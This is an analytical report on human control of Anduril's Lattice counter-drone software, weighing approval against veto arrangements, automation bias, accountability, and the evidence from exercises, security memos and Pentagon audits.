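The comparison isn't controlled, since a cruiser has a larger crew than a Patriot battery and faces different threats. It also predates the *Gettysburg* shootdown by a month, and the Navy's approach didn't prevent the *Vincennes* disaster.

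### Twelve tracks in a minute

Suppose twelve tracks labelled hostile arrive in one minute and the operator needs ten seconds to review each, so she can review only six in that minute. As before, the system does not engage the other six if it needs her approval, but it does if she can only veto engagements. The table assumes that she correctly judges the six she reviews.

| Arrangement | All twelve are hostile | All twelve are friendly |
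|---|---|---|
| Approval | The system engages six and six get through | The system attacks none |
| Veto | The system engages all twelve | The system attacks six |

But her review may not be perfect. If she made errors of commission as often as Skitka's students, she would let the system attack about four of the six friendly aircraft she reviewed, bringing the total losses to about four under approval and ten under veto. At the cadets' rate, she would make such a mistake about once in every two attacks of this size, so nearly all the losses under veto would come from the six tracks she never looked at. Better training can reduce her mistakes in review, but it doesn't help with tracks she has no time to review.

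Real attacks will usually fall between the two columns. Let q be the chance that an unreviewed track labelled hostile really is hostile. Let H be the harm from letting a hostile drone through and F the harm from attacking a friendly aircraft. For each unreviewed track, approval has an expected cost of q × H and veto has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F. Veto is better when:

q > F / (F + H)

If attacking a friendly aircraft and failing to attack a hostile one are equally harmful, a "hostile" label has to be right more than half the time to justify an attack. If attacking a friendly aircraft is ten times worse, the label has to be right more than 91% of the time, and if it is 100 times worse, more than 99%. A commander who has grounded all friendly aircraft can be confident that the label is very likely right. That confidence isn't justified when a medical helicopter is on its way in, and attacking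 the helicopter by mistake would also be much more harmful.

The commander can choose different arrangements for different tracks. The system could require approval for anything as large as a crewed aircraft and allow a veto for small drones. It could also put the most doubtful labels at the top of the queue. Suppose ten of the twelve tracks are hostile and two are friendly. If the operator picks six to review at random, on average one friendly aircraft goes unreviewed. If the software is good at identifying which of its labels are doubtful, both could be among the six she reviews.

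### Which remedies work?

Sorting the queue this way depends on a measure of uncertainty, which the disposition in Lattice's published format doesn't include. There is some evidence that people use such information well. Skitka gave 70 students a written emergency in which a computer and the engine gauges indicated different engines to shut down. When the students knew how reliable each source was, they generally followed the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that people make errors of commission mainly because they don't look at the other evidence. But the students were shown the conflicting evidence and didn't have to respond to an attack. The displayed confidence figure also has to be accurate, and double-counting evidence, for example, would make it too high.

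Showing the supervisor more information doesn't always help. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, warn that explanations can encourage misplaced trust if they are too simple or take too much effort to follow. Reading a paragraph about how the software reached its conclusion would take up most of a ten-second review. A better display might show the camera image next to the label, with a short note such as "radar only, last seen 8 seconds ago".

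The evidence that adding a second person prevents these errors is weak. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students who worked alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference either. The second student had multiplication problems to do and watched the same display as the first, so this wasn't a fully independent check. If two people each overlook 41% of the software's omissions and their mistakes are independent, both will overlook only 17%. If the second person relies on the first, or both rely on the same screen, the figure stays close to 41%.

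An independent check of a Lattice track would therefore need different evidence, such as a call to the control tower by someone who hasn't seen the label. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, proposes a second authority for riskier AI-recommended strikes. It also suggests that operators read out the software's confidence and data source, and that the commander acknowledge each item. The site offers no trial results. The suggestions are sensible for a strike with a 90-second window but would be hard to follow with twelve tracks in a minute.

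Training on failures has better support. In the same experiment, some students learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. On average, they followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by students with the usual training. But they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions and made no fewer errors of omission. Telling students that they must verify each instruction, without explaining these errors, had no clear effect. The training on errors only described them, and practising with faulty tracks might help more.

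Units can give operators that practice on the job by inserting known test errors. Airports do something similar with software that adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. Wolfe's results suggest that this should help because it makes errors less rare, but none of the experiments described here tested it on a weapon system. The test errors would also help measure each operator's miss rate. An operator who catches all of 30 test errors could still have a true miss rate as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. After 300 test errors without a miss, that upper limit falls to about 1%. A false track could distract the operator from a real one or cause a real launch, so a unit should run such tests with the weapons locked and no attack expected.

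The case for limiting tracks per operator is mostly arithmetic. Twelve reviews of ten seconds each take two minutes of work, so two operators could barely finish in one minute, even if they divided the tracks perfectly. A sensible limit would leave some slack. But the enemy decides how many drones to send, and a limit set for twelve doesn't provide more operators when 40 arrive. A commander also needs a rule for the tracks that exceed the limit, which again means choosing between approval and veto. A limit also conflicts with Anduril's promise of fewer operators.

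### The case for leaving more to the software

A human supervisor can also make a good system worse. Suppose the software labels 1,000 tracks and gets 20 wrong. The operator corrects half of those, but also changes 2% of the 980 correct labels, or about 20. There are now about 30 wrong labels instead of 20. Supervision reduces errors only if the operator corrects more labels than she spoils, which becomes harder as the software improves. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data and shot down an airliner.

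The harm from each error matters as well as the number of errors. If most of the supervisor's wrong changes are from "hostile" to "unknown", the base may miss some chances to shoot at drones, but she may still be worth having if she corrects the labels of friendly helicopters. It may also make sense to let her stop an attack more easily than start one, because a mistaken order to hold fire is often less harmful than a mistaken order to attack.

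Saturation attacks are a stronger argument for autonomy. With 60 tracks in a minute, the operator could review only six, and if each engagement needed approval, the other 54 drones would get through. Remedies that depend on careful checking wouldn't help much. A commander who insists on approval in such an attack is accepting casualties among the people on the base, and that also needs a moral justification. But this argument supports a veto, or permission in advance, only during an attack that large, and doesn't justify leaving the automatic mode on during a quiet night.

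Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, made a more general argument in a TED talk in April 2025. He said that there is no moral high ground in using a landmine that can't distinguish a school bus full of children from Russian armour. He argues that smarter weapons can discriminate better and so kill fewer of the wrong people. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to all autonomy in weapons, because armies have long used weapons that can't discriminate at all, and a missile that can recognise a bus and turn away is better than those.

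But a landmine is a very low standard. The relevant comparison for Lattice is between a smart weapon that waits for approval and the same weapon acting without it, which Luckey's example doesn't address. Telling a bus from a tank also only requires classifying the vehicle, and a better camera won't necessarily show whose side a quadcopter is on. A faulty software update could also mislabel the same kind of aircraft at every base that installs it, whereas a tired operator makes mistakes at only one. Luckey may be right that software will eventually identify aircraft better than people do, but showing this would require error rates measured in realistic conditions, including with friendly aircraft nearby.

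### Who answers for a mistake?

A further objection to autonomy is that a machine can't be punished or held to account, but keeping a person at the screen may only provide someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. It is unfair to hold an operator fully responsible for a shot if she has three seconds to approve a label that she can't check. Holding her responsible may not make her more careful either. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

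Responsibility should depend on what each person knew and could control. With the twelve tracks, the operator should answer for carelessness in the six reviews she carried out. For the other six, most of the responsibility lies with the commander who chose the veto, set the number of people on shift and allowed friendly aircraft into the area. The Cove cites the rules on command responsibility in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't ratified that treaty, but its military law also holds commanders responsible for some failures of supervision.

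Engineers and purchasing officials also make choices that an operator can't undo. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The group wants officials to certify the design before they award a contract. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should stop asking whether a human is in or on the loop, because those terms set no minimum for what that person contributes. He would require meaningful human control, established at several stages from development to use.

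One danger of spreading responsibility this widely is that everyone can blame someone else. The company may be especially hard to hold liable in an American court. A 1988 Supreme Court decision gives military contractors a defence against claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of.

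Naming one person in advance as responsible for the default, another for staffing and a third for approving each software update would help. Investigators would also need a record of what was on the operator's screen, which tracks she opened and for how long. A log of button presses isn't enough, and neither is her memory, as shown by the pilots who remembered evidence that didn't exist.

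## What have tests and audits shown about human control of Lattice?

None of the experiments on automation bias used Lattice, so they can't show how often its operators catch a wrong label. The military has tested Lattice, but mainly to find out whether other equipment connects to it and whether drones are brought down. Much less is public about whether the labels were right, who approved the shots, or whether anyone could have stopped them.

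### Falcon Peak 26.2

Northern Command's exercise at Yuma in September 2026 was the fourth Falcon Peak and the first to use Lattice. Vincent reports that it had separate trials for interceptor drones, shotgun-based weapons and sensors. Usually the customer already has a version of Lattice and brings in other systems to connect to it, but this time the proving ground ran Lattice itself.

The arrangement makes products easier to compare because they all feed the same software. But it made Lattice the standard for measuring other equipment, not the main thing under test. If Lattice merged two tracks or mislabelled one, the testers could blame the sensor or miss the error, unless they had a separate record of where each drone was. Test ranges often keep such records, so Yuma may have one.

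Becky Farmer, a spokesperson for Northern Command, told reporters that the exercise was meant to help identify both hostile drones and hobbyists' drones. She said that telling whether a drone is friendly is "key to this fight." A measure of how often drones were identified correctly would be the most useful result of the exercise, but Vincent's article, published as the exercise was ending, doesn't give one. The article mentions 15 to 30 opportunities for interceptions, without making clear whether that is per vendor. It also shows a pile of broken drones, so some interceptions evidently worked.

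It also isn't public whether the operators approved each target, a group of targets, or a rule that covered everything in the test area. We also don't know whether any friendly drones flew among the targets. If none did, the exercise couldn't have shown whether an operator would spare one.

### Switching Fury's software in flight

In February 2026, the uncrewed jet Fury switched between Lattice and Hivemind, Shield AI's autonomy software, without landing. It completed the same mission points, designed to resemble combat, under both programs, according to Gerald Mako's post for the Lieber Institute. In further trials with an Air Force unit at Edwards Air Force Base, operators led launch, recovery and the assignment of new tasks during a mission. Mako doesn't describe a decision to fire in any of these trials.

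Being able to switch software lets the Air Force replace a supplier without replacing the aircraft, but it also means that a successful test of Fury under Hivemind is not evidence about Fury under Lattice. Mako describes independent monitors that keep Hivemind's behaviour within set limits during flight. He doesn't describe an equivalent for Lattice, though one may exist. He reports that Anduril relies on extensive simulation and then checks the results in flight. He warns that proprietary algorithms are hard to validate fully when an enemy is jamming.

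The switch between programs also needs testing. Suppose a pilot approves an attack on a boat while Lattice is running, and ten seconds later the aircraft changes to Hivemind. The approval might carry over or lapse. If she cancelled the attack just before the change, Hivemind might not have received the cancellation. Making every approval lapse at the switch would be cautious, but in a fast fight she could miss her chance to fire.

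The number of combinations grows quickly. If each of the two companies has three versions in use, there are six versions to test separately and nine pairs to test together. A switch can go in either direction within each pair, which makes 18 kinds of handover. Simulation can cover many of them, and a common interface reduces the differences. But each added version makes it harder to retest changed software, as the directive requires, and an investigator would need to know which version was running when the aircraft fired.

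### The Army's security memo

Only certain people should have the right to order an attack, and software can't enforce that unless it can identify its users. The Army found a serious weakness of this kind in an early prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, the general network described earlier. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing."

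According to Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorised user of the platform could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job. The platform didn't log what users did. It also hosted other companies' applications that the Army hadn't assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli thought an adversary might gain lasting, undetectable access.

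Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir, its partner, said its own platform had no vulnerabilities. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing such risks. The Army also said it had mitigated several of them, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

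These replies are plausible, because the prototype was only months old and such reviews are meant to find faults early. But they come from the organisations responsible for the system, and neither Anduril nor the Army denied that the faults had existed. Soldiers were also soon using the prototype for more than viewing maps. In an article of 30 September, Anduril praised its performance in a Colorado exercise in which soldiers fired 26 live howitzer missions.

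The memo is weaker evidence about Lattice itself. Lattice now carries much of the network's data, but Reuters doesn't attribute any of the flaws to it. The memo also concerned a prototype for general command, not the version of Lattice that a base uses against drones.

Almost a year later, Army officials described tighter checks in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Security teams scan new software continuously, and every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it in operations. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the network's defences alongside its tests. These measures address the complaint about unchecked applications, but they are only indirect evidence that the Army has fixed the access rules and logs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has also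 examined the network, but its report *Army Modernization* (2026) focuses on schedules and costs.

### Why logins and logs matter to the order to fire

Suppose 60 people at a base have Lattice accounts, and four of them are allowed to send an interceptor to attack. If every account can open every application, the other 56 can send one too, and only their orders forbid it. Armies also rely on orders when they issue rifles, and most soldiers obey, but orders won't stop an intruder with a stolen password.

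The intruder might not need access to the weapon. In Anduril's published design, any authorised user or service can override a track's disposition. An intruder who stole one account with that permission could relabel a friendly helicopter as hostile on every screen, and an honest operator might then approve the attack.

Access controls can prevent some of this, and logs help people detect and investigate it. A log can show who changed the label, who approved the shot, and how many seconds passed before someone tried to cancel it. Lattice records some of these details, such as the author of a task, but if a program filled in the name, it doesn't prove who was at the keyboard. And if five people on a shift share one login, even an excellent log shows only that one of them acted.

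Strict access limits are also risky, because the base may be unable to defend itself if the only officer with permission to fire is wounded or loses her connection. An emergency login that works immediately and is conspicuously logged would probably be safer than giving everyone full access all the time.

### The Navy's drone boats

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that drone boats running on Lattice had failed during a Navy exercise. Military personnel worked overnight and were still towing boats to shore at 9 the next morning, according to the extract in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. In a follow-up report, four sailors accused Anduril of safety and security violations and of misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately. The Navy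 said it had handled the exercise safely.

Both accounts could be true, since a crew can deal safely with a dangerous fault. The sailors' warning deserves weight because they were there and such comments are unusual in a routine report. But it reaches the public third-hand, and the extract contains no explanation of what was wrong with the configuration. The most important questions for human control are whether the boats stopped by themselves and whether they still obeyed commands. The towing suggests that nobody could order them home. An armed boat that stops working is less dangerous than one that keeps attacking, although at night it is still a hazard to other vessels.

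Anduril acknowledged the setbacks reported by the Journal but said such difficulties were inherent in weapons development, according to All Global News' *Anduril Autonomous Weapons*. Responding to a different report, about the company's aircraft, spokesperson Shannon Prior told Reuters that the failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* describes one of those failures, in which an Altius drone fell 2.4 kilometres at a Florida air base. That crash is evidence about the drone's reliability in flight, but it doesn't show who controls its weapons.

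The sailors complained about how Anduril had behaved and what it had told the military, as well as about the software. Anduril is right that a company that never fails a test probably isn't testing hard enough, but that doesn't answer the complaints about its behavior and its statements to the military.

The Navy had other accidents with drone boats in 2025, involving two makers, Saronic and BlackSea. In one, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water, Reuters reported. A person with direct knowledge blamed human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. These accidents show why a stop command needs testing on every machine that connects to Lattice, though they shouldn't count against Lattice itself. The command can fail when two companies'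 programs communicate poorly, even if each program works well alone.

### Ten AI projects at the Pentagon

GAO has also studied how the Pentagon oversees AI more generally. For *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), it surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know whether anyone would. Six had identified risks in operational use, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

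Four officials also told GAO that their projects' requirements didn't match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. These principles, from a 2021 memo, encourage monitoring but aren't binding, as GAO's Alissa Czyz explained in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

A system can get worse at identifying objects without any change to its software. For example, if a manufacturer starts selling a hobby drone that looks like a military one, an error rate from last year's tests no longer applies. Someone has to monitor the system for new mistakes and tell the crews about them.

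None of the press accounts of the review names Lattice among the ten projects. The Russian newspaper *Argumenty i Fakty* describes seven of them, including sensors to help a future Army vehicle spot drones, target recognition for uncrewed Navy vessels, and a Special Operations Command system that lets different makers' drones work together. Lattice could be one of the other three, or a component of a project with another name, so the review can't be used as a finding for or against it.

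Officials gave these answers in the summer of 2025, when some of the projects were at an early stage, so "don't know" may have meant that nobody had decided yet. GAO also warned that ten cases can't show how common a problem is across the Pentagon, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026.

The evidence on staffing is firmer. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan were unfinished in April. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the staff shortage. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that appropriate human judgment depends on understanding a system's limits through rigorous testing and training.

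### Faster approvals for counter-drone weapons

The Pentagon is trying to spend less time on reviews. Besides the ten-day target for legal reviews, Hegseth's memo of 28 September bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk". They must also use one another's test results and approvals. ExecutiveGov reports that if the risk appears low or manageable in testing, officials are to issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues.

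The memo calls for speed because waiting can also get people killed. It requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). Suppose a hostile drone flies over a base twice a week, and a second service takes 60 days to repeat a sound review of an interceptor. About 17 drones will fly over while the base waits, and the second review may add very little. Under the memo, delivering a weapon counts as a success only if its operators have the training and permission to use it lawfully and safely. The memo doesn't change the existing rules on when they may use it.

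The risk is greatest with software, because it changes much more often than a launcher. Suppose each update increases the rate of false "hostile" labels by 5% of its current value. No single update would look like a material change, but after 14 of them the rate would have almost doubled. Defending a remote border post and defending a base beside a busy airport may also look like the "same use" on a form, although the base has far more friendly aircraft nearby that the system could hit by mistake.

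Ten days is enough time for a lawyer to read a test report, but not to run a missing test. The ten days begin only when she has the required information, so she could refuse to start without figures on mistaken identification. But delays and refusals create paperwork for the official responsible, and a rejection requires a signed explanation. ExecutiveGov lists no similar requirement for approvals, so a cautious official may find it easier to approve a request.

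The memo also aims to cut the time tested systems wait for "authority to operate", the permission to run software on military networks, from months to days or weeks. The Army's experience gives this some support, since its reviewer found serious faults early, and the Army and Anduril say they dealt with the faults quickly. But that worked because the reviewer was free to call the system very high risk, which is harder to do if every objection counts as a delay.

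The corrected version of 5 November mostly changes which lawyers handle the paperwork. Vincent reports that it removes a deputy general counsel for drone programmes from the process, along with a line about that lawyer helping to coordinate reviews before fielding. The reported corrections do not change the ten-day target or the limit on repeated reviews.

### The missing figures

No public test of Lattice gives a false identification rate, which is how often it labels a friendly or harmless object as hostile. Even a low rate on a test range could mislead because, as with Patriot, the share of "hostile" labels that are wrong depends on how many friendly or harmless objects are nearby. If the software recognises every hostile drone and mislabels 1% of harmless objects, about 99% of its "hostile" labels will be right on a range with ten of each. Near a busy base with ten hostile drones and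 990 harmless objects, only about half will be right.

Small exercises can't establish that such errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the software mislabels fewer than one friendly aircraft in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent passes by friendly aircraft without a mistake. Thirty interceptions at Falcon Peak would be far too few, even if every target had been a fair test of identification.

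The rate at which operators override the software is also missing, and it would be useful only alongside a record of which recommendations were wrong. For example, if two operators each see 500 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and one rejects exactly those ten while the other rejects ten at random, both have an override rate of 2%, but the second will usually catch none of the mistakes.

There is also no public measure of how performance changes as more drones arrive. The Army had four successes out of four at Yuma, but that count doesn't show whether the targets arrived together. An average can also hide a sharp drop in performance against groups. If the software and its operator handle 90 single drones correctly and then get five wrong in an attack by ten, their overall score is still 95%.

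The military may have better figures than it has published. Joint Interagency Task Force 401 adopted standard guidelines for testing counter-drone equipment in March, which should make results from different trials easier to compare. The military has a good reason to keep the saturation limit secret, because an enemy who knew how many drones a base could handle could send more. It has less reason to withhold figures on mistakes about friendly aircraft, since their crews need to know the risk before they fly near the base.
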